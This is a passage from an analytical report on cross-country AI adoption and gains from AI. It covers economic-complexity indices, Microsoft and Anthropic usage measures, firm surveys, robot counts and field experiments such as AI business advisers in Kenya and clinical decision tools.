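*Mapping AI Economic Complexity* instead applies the methods of complexity research to 103 products that the World Trade Organization classes as AI-enabling, including chips and the equipment for making and testing them. These products made up 12.4 percent of world exports in 2023, worth $2.82 trillion, and the five largest exporters sold 55 percent of them. The products are more complex than average, and 58 percent rank in the top quarter of all goods by complexity.

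The index starts from a sum over the AI-enabling products:

F_c = Σ_p M_cp · q_p

M_cp is again 1 where country c specialises in product p, and q_p is the product's complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. F is therefore the number of AI-enabling products in which the country specialises, multiplied by their average complexity. The published index, AECI, is F standardised in the same way as the ECI.

A second index, AECP, measures potential. For each AI-enabling product in which a country does not yet specialise, it multiplies the product's complexity by its relatedness to everything the country already exports. It then averages and standardises the results.

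| 2023 | Specialisations (of 103) | Average complexity | AECI | AECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.691 | 4.00 | 1.52 |
| China | 66 | 0.623 | 3.67 | 4.14 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.654 | 3.54 | 3.38 |
| United States | 53 | 0.656 | 2.99 | 1.92 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.666 | 2.98 | 0.84 |

Japan leads China because its products are more complex on average, although it specialises in two fewer products. Such cases are rare, and across 162 economies F had a correlation of 0.997 with a plain count of specialisations. Weighting by complexity makes hardly any difference because average complexity varies little among the leaders, while the counts vary widely.

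Counting products also doesn't measure how much a country dominates any one of them. Taiwan makes many of the chips that AI runs on, but each type of chip counts once, like any other product on the list. The United States ranks fourth because it specialises in many AI-enabling goods, even though they make up a smaller share of its exports than of world exports.

The paper then tests whether early potential predicted later change, comparing averages for 2007–2011 with averages for 2019–2023 in 141 economies and holding constant each country's starting ECI, income and value of the outcome. AI-enabling goods' share of exports rose about 0.8 percentage points more in countries whose unstandardised potential was 0.05 higher (p = 0.011). This result would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing three outcomes. The estimates for the AECI (p = 0.29) and the number of specialisations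 (p = 0.13) were also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Countries with more potential seem to have sold more of what they already made, with no clear sign that they moved into new products.

Unlike Mandon's, this regression includes income, but its outcome is hardware exports. The published results also omit the coefficient on the ECI itself, so they do not show whether complexity in general helped.

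A country can make AI hardware without absorbing much AI. A factory that assembles servers for foreign data centres raises its country's score even if local hospitals have never used a model. The United Arab Emirates is closer to the opposite case, since it has many AI users but imports its chips. Hardware exports bring income, some bargaining power and engineers who understand computing. But the export data include the value of imported components, and many of the products have uses outside AI. The paper notes that its measures omit software, services, access to compute, and adoption.

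### Where venture capital goes

Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, is a more forward-looking measure than exports. In *The Geoeconomics of Venture Capital*, Leroy, Marim and colleagues (2026) took the countries with the most funding and sorted their start-ups into 18 technologies. They applied the RCA test to investment instead of exports and ranked countries with a version of the ECI method. The United States and Israel ranked highest in 2024, followed by China, France and Japan.

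AI ranked only sixth among the technologies. The method gives low scores to technologies that many countries specialise in, and seven countries specialised in AI, compared with two in cloud computing.

Leroy and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true at the top, but Sweden fell from seventh in 2023 to last of sixteen in 2024. It would have been ninth if the calculation had used two years of investment instead of one. Because the index applies a yes-or-no test to each of 18 technologies, one large deal can change a country's position. The index also assigns a start-up to the country of its headquarters, whoever owns it. The index may help show where new technology will come from, but Leroy and colleagues did not compare it with AI use, and start-ups often sell mainly to foreign customers.

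### The missing test

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested whether the ECI predicts measured AI use or measured gains from AI when income is held constant, though several come close.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tried to predict three measures of AI use from income, the share of workers in white-collar jobs, and exposure, an estimate of how much of a country's work AI could speed up. Income alone explained 84 percent of the variation in use of Anthropic's Claude, 87 percent in countries' ranking on ChatGPT use, and 60 percent in Microsoft's estimate of the share of people who use AI. Adding white-collar work raised these figures to 86, 91 and 67 percent, and exposure then added almost nothing. Adding the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) to the same regressions could explain at most another 14, 9 and 33 percentage points.

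The exposure scores also give some reason to doubt that the ECI would add much. Japan ranks first for complexity and Australia only near the middle, but Japan scores 0.316 for exposure and Australia 0.322, which means the kind of work that current AI can do is about as common in both countries.

*Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* uses Anthropic's own data to argue that income explains Claude use poorly among middle-income countries, which may leave more room for other explanations there. Liu and Wang, in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, found that India, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico used generative AI more than their incomes would suggest. The main predictors they list are internet infrastructure, a service-oriented economy and English proficiency. A complexity index built from goods exports doesn't directly measure any of these.

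*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), is the closest study on gains from AI. It estimates how many hours Claude saves on each kind of task, values those hours at local wages, and scales the result up to all AI products. Across 86 countries, richer ones gained more relative to GDP. Income no longer predicted gains once Fan and Nguyen accounted for the regulation part of the AIPI, the size of the service sector and several other factors, but regulation and service-sector size did. They left out the other parts of the AIPI because these are too closely tied to income to separate their effects.

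Their outcome is an estimate of time saved, based on Claude's own estimates of hours. They did not include the ECI. Combining their result with Mandon's does not show that complexity raises gains by raising preparedness, because the part of the AIPI that complexity predicts may not be the part that predicts gains.

Projections cannot fill the gap either. *AI meets trade* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a model of trade between countries to estimate income gains from AI over the next decade. If those gains rose with complexity, that would mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

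A proper test could start with this regression:

Y_c = α + β · ECI_c + f(income_c) + γ · Z_c + ε_c

Y is a measure of AI use or of output gained from it, and Z stands for services, schooling, English and internet access. The function f is a curve because, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the share of people using AI rises more slowly at high incomes. If the model used a straight line, the ECI could capture the bend and look like a cause. The researcher should also use the ECI and income from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so that AI cannot have affected them. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, does this with output per worker in 2019.

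Even then, the estimate of β would be imprecise. If income and the ECI share 78 percent of their variation, the standard error on β is 1/√(1 − 0.78), or about 2.1 times what it would be if they were unrelated. A sample of 100 countries would give about as much information as 22 would if they were unrelated. Most of that information would come from countries whose income is high for their ECI, such as Australia, Norway and the Gulf states, or low for it, such as Thailand, Hungary and Mexico. The ECI is least reliable for these countries, because of raw materials in the first group and foreign-owned assembly in the second. The error would tend to pull β towards zero, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter. Repeating the test with the software and research versions of the ECI would help.

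A better way to measure gains from AI is to compare industries within each country. Researchers would test whether output per hour since 2022 has grown faster in industries whose work suits AI than in others, and whether that difference is larger in countries with more complex economies. Because the comparison is within each country, a war or recession that affects all its industries equally would not distort it. Researchers would still have to let the difference vary with income. Statistics at this level of detail are published late and are sparse for poor countries, so the first results would mostly describe rich ones.

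Researchers should also repeat either test every year, because the two expectations about who gains differ on whether β will shrink as models improve.

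## Records and surveys of AI use by country

Most data on who uses AI come from AI companies' records and from surveys. Some measure breadth, the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Fewer measure depth, how much of their work people do with it, and almost none measure the effect on output.

A simple equation shows why the distinction matters:

G = b · h · s

Here G is the percentage gain in output, b is the share of workers who use AI, h is the share of their hours in which they use it, and s is the share of those hours that it saves. The equation assumes that workers turn all the time they save into more output. Suppose 64 percent of workers in one country use AI for 2 percent of their hours, and 25 percent in another use it for 10 percent of their hours. If AI saves a fifth of that time in both countries, output rises by 0.26 percent in the first and 0.5 percent in the second,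 even though a much larger share of workers use AI in the first.

### How Microsoft estimates its usage rate

The broadest data set is Microsoft's usage rate, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from Windows telemetry, the usage records that computers send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Microsoft's technical paper, describes the full method.

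Microsoft first calculates what share of a country's Windows users visited an AI service, counting only people who used their computers for at least 90 minutes in a month, for any purpose. It tracks 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that one visit to a chatbot counts the same as daily use, so the rate measures only how widely AI is used.

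Microsoft then multiplies this share by a score for how many people have a computer or tablet. The score is 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person and about 1 for countries with the most. The result, d, is the share of people who use AI on a computer. To estimate the share who use it on a phone, m, Microsoft multiplies d by the ratio of phone to computer traffic on the web as a whole. The usage rate is d + m − dm, where the last term removes people counted twice.

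Suppose 30 percent of a country's Windows users visit an AI site, its device score is 0.5, and phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. Then d is 15 percent, m is 22.5 percent and the usage rate is 34 percent. More than half of the estimate comes from phones, which Microsoft hardly observes. If people in that country used AI on their phones only half as much as they used the rest of the web, the true rate would be about 25 percent.

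Two other adjustments make countries look more alike than they are. Where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average, its own data get half the weight. Microsoft gives countries with too little data a regional figure. Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and nine of their neighbours therefore all have the same usage rate for early 2026, 10.1 percent, which can't be used to compare them.

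China is the biggest problem in these data. Microsoft warns that its Chinese data are incomplete, and its list of services omits ByteDance's Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots. The technical paper gives two figures for China in the first half of 2025: 15.4 percent, averaged over a period starting in late 2024, and 20 percent, a three-month average after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free model. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. The official count may be too high, but Microsoft's figure is probably much too low.

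### Who uses AI

Microsoft published its newest figures, which cover 147 economies, on September 21, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The table below compares them with the previous quarter's figures, from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Usage rate (percent) | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
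| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Japan | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Global North | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The newer figures for the Emirates and the world come from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (InfoQuest, 2026). The rest come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家.

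The gap in AI use between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the spring of 2026. Use grew at nearly the same proportional rate in both, with use in the North 1.75 times that in the South at the start and 1.78 times at the end. The gap in points will keep growing for a while and then close if the South is following the same path a few years behind, but it will last if the South's growth stops early for lack of internet connections or suitable jobs. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

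The United States, which builds most of the world's frontier models, ranked 21st in both quarters. This is the clearest sign in the data that a country's position in AI development is a poor guide to how widely its people use AI. Use of Anthropic's Claude shows a smaller gap between development and depth of use.

South Korea had the largest rise, from a usage rate of 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, which moved it from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits government policy, a craze for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT, and better models. Over three generations of models, the best free version of ChatGPT scored 16, then 75, then 100 on South Korea's university entrance exam. If the models' better Korean helped drive adoption, a good part of South Korea's progress came from a change in the models and not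 in the country. That would fit the expectation that AI can make up for what a country lacks, though the evidence measures use, not the gains from it.

Language can't be the whole explanation, however. Models also improved in Japanese, from about 50 percent to about 80 percent on a standard knowledge test, and Japan's usage has grown almost as fast as South Korea's in percentage terms. But Japan started much lower and is still far behind.

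To explain AI use in the Emirates, Microsoft points to the appointment of an AI minister in 2017, early use of AI in public services, and public trust. In a 2025 survey, 67 percent of people there trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the country, where it is helping to build a large data centre, and it does not compare the Emirates with countries that adopted similar policies and saw little growth. Trust may also be as much a result of use as a cause.

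### Income and the use of Claude

Anthropic's usage index comes closer to measuring depth of use, because a heavy user adds more to it than a light one. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country that scores 2 uses Claude twice as much as its working-age population would suggest. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20.

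The two measures differ considerably for India. Its usage rate in Microsoft's data, 17.6 percent, was almost exactly the world average in early 2026, but its use of Claude was about a quarter of what its population would suggest. Many Indians use AI, but apparently not much for the programming and office work that Claude's customers largely pay for. Use of one company's product is an imperfect guide to a country's total AI use, though, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

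Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent more GDP per person use Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person, and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. Strauss argues in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that this relationship fails among middle-income countries. If so, the strong overall fit would come mainly from the difference between rich and poor countries.

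Part of that failure would occur even if Anthropic's rule held everywhere. Murugan and colleagues report that income explains 84 percent of the variation in Claude use across all countries. In a group of countries where incomes are half as spread out (on a logarithmic scale), the same rule with the same amount of noise would explain only 57 percent. A weak fit among middle-income countries therefore does not by itself refute the rule. Strauss's case would be stronger if Claude use also rose less steeply with income in those countries.

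Microsoft's data also show that AI use differs a great deal among countries with similar incomes. In the first half of 2025, Jordan and Iran both had a GDP per person of about $4,460, but 25.4 percent of working-age Jordanians used AI, compared with 9.6 percent of Iranians. Sri Lanka and the Philippines were both at about $3,800, with rates of 6.2 and 17.1 percent. Iran's figure is unreliable because Microsoft has little data there, and sanctions limit which services Iranians can reach. The difference between Sri Lanka and the Philippines is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with Liu and Wang's finding that English and a large service sector are associated with more AI use.

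### What holds poorer countries back

The most basic obstacle to AI use is lack of internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1 percent of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the Global South. Dividing the usage rates by these figures gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had had the North's internet access in early 2026, and the same share of its people online had used AI, its usage rate would have been about 21 percent instead of 15.4, which would have closed a little under half of the gap with the North.

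This is probably an upper limit on the effect of connections alone. People who are already online in poor countries tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who are offline, so the next people to connect would probably use AI less. *Measuring AI Diffusion* acknowledges this but offers some evidence of unmet demand. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own data, 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. In Zambia, 34 percent of people online used AI, compared with 12 percent of the whole working-age population.

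Some of the paper's other figures for AI use among people online are unusable. Burundi's is 55 percent, higher than Norway's. Microsoft had too little data for Burundi, so it used the East African average and divided that by Burundi's very small share of people online.

Digital skills differ about as much as internet access. About 70 percent of internet users in the North have basic information and data skills, compared with 48 percent in the South. Cost is another obstacle, since paid versions of American chatbots require a credit card and a subscription priced for rich countries. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its market share is highest where American services are restricted or unavailable, at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. A free model can therefore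 remove the cost obstacle quickly, but internet access and digital skills take years to build.

Getting more people online would increase the breadth of AI use, but the effect on output depends on what they do with AI. In countries where most people farm, trade in markets or do other manual work, a chatbot can help with a few decisions but can't do much of the work. Depth of use may stay low in these countries even after breadth has caught up.

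### Complexity and use side by side

The following comparison of economic complexity with AI use was compiled for this reference. The complexity ranks come mainly from Harvard's *Atlas of Economic Complexity 10.0 brings new data and product space design*, which uses trade data for 2022. The exceptions are India and the Emirates, for which the source is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. WIPO (2023) ranked India 46th and did not place the Emirates among the top three countries in their region, the third of which ranked 42nd.

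| Country | ECI rank | Usage rate, January–March 2026 (percent) | Usage rank (of 147) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 22.5 | 48 |
| South Korea | 2 | 37.1 | 16 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 37.8 | 14 |
| Singapore | 4 | 63.4 | 2 |
| Germany | 6 | 31.1 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 42.2 | 8 |
| United States | 14 | 31.3 | 21 |
| China | 18 | 16.4 (probably too low) | 69 |
| United Arab Emirates | below 42 | 70.1 | 1 |
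| India | 46 | 17.6 | 63 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated in this group. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched, is between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on whether the Emirates rank above or below India on complexity. But these ten countries were chosen for their importance, and most are rich, so they are not a fair sample. The correlation would be higher among all countries, because poor countries tend to have both simple exports and few AI users.

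A slightly better comparison holds income roughly constant. In the data that *Measuring AI Diffusion* uses, eight economies had a GDP per person between $31,500 and $34,000. Five of them have complex exports: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Slovenia and the Czech Republic. Their usage rates in early 2026 averaged 30.1 percent. The other three, Spain, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, averaged 31.6 percent. Spain had the highest rate of the eight (44.2 percent), Kuwait the lowest (21.1 percent) and Japan the second lowest. Eight economies are too few to rule out a moderate effect of complexity, but there is no sign of a large one here.

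Readiness scores are no better at predicting AI use in some cases. Japan, Sri Lanka and Rwanda all score well on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index for their income and complexity, but Sri Lanka and Rwanda had usage rates of just over 7 percent, less than half the average for the Global South.

All of this evidence concerns how widely AI is used, which was never the main point of the argument that know-how matters. People can open a chatbot without engineers or experienced managers. Know-how should matter more when a firm has to rebuild a process around AI, so firms' use is a better place to look for its effect.

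### From people to firms

Surveys of firms give a very different ranking from Microsoft's. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Rates were highest in Denmark (42 percent), Finland (38) and Sweden (35), and lowest in Romania (5) and in Poland and Bulgaria (both between 8 and 9).

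In Microsoft's data for the second half of 2025, the same share of people used AI in Finland and Bulgaria (27.3 percent), and the shares in Denmark (28.7 percent) and Poland (28.5 percent) were almost equal. But a Danish firm is five times as likely to use AI as a Polish one.

Microsoft's blending of European figures with the global average may explain some of the similarity between Poland and Denmark in how many people use AI. The difference between their firms is too large to be explained that way. A Polish accountant can use ChatGPT without telling anyone, and the firm would not report that in a survey. Whether employees' use of AI leads to use by their firms seems to depend on things that Denmark has more of. Know-how and management may be among them, but Denmark is also about three times as rich as Poland, so this comparison can't separate their effects from that of income.

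Eurostat's figure also measures breadth. A firm that transcribes its meetings with AI counts the same as one that has reorganised its customer service around it. The European Central Bank's finding that only 7 percent of firms used AI significantly is a better guide to depth and suggests that much of the recorded use is shallow.

Singapore is near the top in both complexity and AI use, but its managers appear no further along than those elsewhere in agreeing on an AI strategy. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports the Singapore results of Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, which surveyed employees who use AI. Two-thirds of the users there said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 percent worldwide. But only 24 percent thought their leaders agreed on an AI strategy, compared with 26 percent worldwide.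 The survey records what employees believe, and they may not know their leaders' plans.

The Milken Institute, a US think tank, found a correlation of 0.85 across about 18 countries between the strength of institutions and use of AI beyond the basics. This is one of the few comparisons between countries that covers depth of use. With so few countries, the margin of error runs from about 0.64 to 0.94. Countries with strong institutions also usually have high incomes, which could explain part of the correlation. If income had a correlation of 0.8 with both measures, which is a guess, the correlation between institutions and advanced use would fall to 0.58 with income held constant. That would still be substantial, but 18 countries are too few to establish it firmly.

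Programming is the occupation with the best records of what people do with AI, because programmers store their work on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In the first quarter of 2026, programmers uploaded code changes 78 percent more often than a year earlier worldwide and 129 percent more often in Japan. Code changes submitted by AI agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million a month over ten months. Japan's programmers are evidently taking up AI quickly although most people there do not use it, so a country with a low overall usage rate can still have heavy use in a particular industry.

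Uploads are a poor measure of output, though. An agent may upload many small changes where a person would have uploaded one large one, and more code does not always mean better or more useful software. Microsoft also reports that the number of US software developers grew by 8.5 percent in 2025. This growth suggests that demand for software has risen along with the amount of code, but it does not show how much AI contributed.

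### Factories

Usage rates are least informative about manufacturing, where absorbing AI may mean installing a camera that spots faulty welds or a robot that adjusts its grip. Records of chatbot use don't include these installations. No good international data exist on AI in factories, so the number of industrial robots is the usual substitute.

China is far ahead in installing industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, and China installed 295,000 of them, or 54 percent. More than 2 million robots were working in Chinese factories by then, and Chinese companies made over half of those installed there that year.

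China's lead is partly due to its size, which can be corrected for by counting robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2023, there were 1,012 in South Korea, 770 in Singapore, 470 in China, 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States. The first five include four of the world's six most complex economies. Japan, 48th in Microsoft's ranking, is among the leaders here, but the Emirates are not. Economic complexity thus seems much more closely related to the use of advanced machines than to the use of chatbots.

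The link exists partly because the car and electronics industries buy most robots and their products also raise a country's complexity score. Robots are also not the same as AI. Most repeat a fixed sequence of movements that an engineer programmed, as they did decades ago. But a country with a large stock of robots has firms that can install automated equipment, technicians who can maintain it and managers who have reorganised production around it. A factory would need these capacities to use AI.

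China's government wants to build on its use of robots. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027, though local officials have reason to report success whether or not a factory's output has improved. Still, the number of robots is hard to reconcile with the view that China is good at developing technology but poor at spreading it, at least in manufacturing. The robot figures do not cover shops, hospitals and small firms, which employ far more people.

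## Experiments on whether AI can supply missing know-how

If an AI model could supply enough of the know-how of technicians and managers in places like China's factories, a country without such people could automate too, and economic complexity measured before AI would no longer predict which countries gain from AI. That argument has five premises, and its conclusion does not follow if any of them is badly wrong.

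1. Missing know-how is the main thing that holds less complex economies back.
2. AI models contain a useful part of that know-how, because they learned from text by people who had it.
3. A person who lacks the know-how can still use it, which means asking a sensible question, telling good advice from bad and carrying it out.
4. The other things that production needs, such as machines, suppliers and customers, are easy enough to get.
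5. Firms in these economies can afford the model.

Most experiments give people free use of a model and then measure their work. They are weak evidence on cost, but better evidence on whether people with little background can use what a model tells them. Cohen and Levinthal's theory gives reason to doubt that they can.

### Weaker workers in capable firms

The studies most favourable to the argument follow employees who all do the same kind of work. One used data from 2020 to 2022 on about 5,000 customer support agents in the Philippines and the United States, whose employer gave them software that suggested replies. The software ran on a model from the GPT-3 generation, far weaker than models on sale now. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could not assign it at random, so they compared agents who got it at different times. According to AI Native Landscape's *Generative AI at Work*, a summary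 of their research, productivity rose by 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices. Marsheck, in *AI for social good*, a review for the research network J-PAL, adds that the most skilled agents' work got slightly worse.

The software in effect spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, so the company already had the know-how. It also had the customers, the product and managers who knew what a good answer looked like. This is good evidence that AI can spread know-how within an organisation, but much weaker evidence that it can bring know-how into one that lacks it.

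Marsheck reports the same pattern among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 in 2023, and among developers at large US companies who used early coding assistants. Later results in programming are mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of roughly 160,000 developers, with data through 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the gains went to experienced ones.

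A worker who does better with AI has not necessarily learned anything. The World Bank's *Making AI work* describes an experiment in which AI tools raised students' marks, most of all for the weakest, but students who had relied on AI did worse in later courses without it. A trial in Nigeria, in which 759 secondary school students practised English with a chatbot, is more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists it among studies that tested students without AI. The World Bank puts the gain at two years' progress in six weeks, though that is partly because students in weak schools learn little in a normal year. If a country that depends on foreign models lost access to them, it would keep only the know-how its people had learned.

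### Business advice in Kenya

Running a business is a harder test than answering customers, because nobody tells the owner which problem to work on. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. A random half got a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which only one owner mentioned afterwards. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

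On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that owners whose businesses started below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. In the working paper, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the loss less than 1 percent of the time, and one as large as the gain about 7 percent.

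The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar answers. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's messages which group the owner was in, it did no better than chance. The two groups differed in which advice they acted on. When weaker owners described changes to their business, 39 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their particular business, such as a new car-wash detergent or another source of power during blackouts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to choose among the suggestions and that the adviser did not supply it.

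This is fairly direct evidence against the premise that people can use know-how they lack, at least with a 2023 model that had only the information owners typed. A current model could read a shop's accounts and prompt the owner for details about competitors before it recommended a discount. Several trials may show whether that helps. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) registered a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala, and IPA, a research nonprofit, is testing a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* runs until July 2027.

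The Kenyan trial is weaker evidence about countries than it may seem, because it compares Kenyans with other Kenyans. Even the stronger businesses were tiny by international standards, with one near the top of the sample making a profit of about $340 a month. If their gain was real, AI supplied something they lacked too.

Evidence on new firms is also mixed. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas of China before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas with more AI skills gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas. Small firms account for the whole increase, and the number of new large firms fell, which fits the paper's explanation that AI replaces managers whom founders of small firms cannot afford. But the increase came in places that already had AI skills, and those places may differ in other ways.

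### Medical advice in Kenyan clinics

Much medical knowledge is written down, so a model should know a good deal of it. Much of Kenya's primary care depends on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent.

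Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the AI tool from April to July 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). In the notes that experts reviewed, officers with the tool had about 70 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Failure was so rare that only a much larger trial could detect a modest benefit.

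Some of the know-how the tool offered did not reach patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts considered 72 percent of these decisions unjustified. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so cost was not the obstacle.

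### Bottlenecks in software

The slowest stage of a process limits the gain from AI. Suppose a workshop needs 100 hours to fill an order for pump parts, 40 for the drawings and 60 for machining. If AI triples the speed of drawing, the drawings take 13.3 hours and the whole order takes 73.3, about 27 percent less. If the same people do both jobs, their output per hour rises by 36 percent. Even instant drawings would leave 60 hours of machining, so output per hour could rise by at most 67 percent. If separate staff make the drawings and a single lathe already runs all day, the workshop ships no more parts than before.

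Software is the field where AI is furthest ahead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The monthly average of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before they enter the product, rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers link roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

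The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely, though slower damage could still appear. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many proposals. Many approved changes without comment, and automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of proposals on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

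*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 percent when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent when they added agents that work alone. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. Four app marketplaces showed a broadly similar pattern, with more new apps overall but no increase in their total use in the first three months. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, where the result could differ.

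Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong that limit is:

Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the output of the AI-assisted stage, H is the human work that follows, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If H stays the same, tripling X raises Y by 24 percent, and unlimited growth in X raises Y by at most 26 percent.

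If this carries over to other industries, AI makes the human stages more valuable, which favours countries that have plenty of people to do them. But He and colleagues also found that developers who adopted AI produced 44 percent more in code collections started since 2022, and only 12 percent more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. This could favour latecomers, because firms with few old systems to work around might absorb AI faster, and many such firms are in less complex economies. Cost could still hold them back, since the company's monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which few firms in poor countries could match.

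### What a model can pass on in text

If a firm that sews shirts wants to make car seat covers, a model can explain the safety standards, work out the cost of an order, write a quotation in German and program a cutting machine. But Otis and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to run a business may not exist in writing, especially in emerging markets, so a model may have had nothing to learn it from.

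Sewing thick material at an even tension is a manual skill that a worker has to practise, even if a model can describe it. The firm also needs heavier machines, foam of the right grade and a technician who can repair a machine the same day. AI can help the firm find suppliers, but it can't put them within an hour's drive, where firms in complex economies often have several.

Some management know-how can be conveyed in words. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. Compared with the rest, these firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms.

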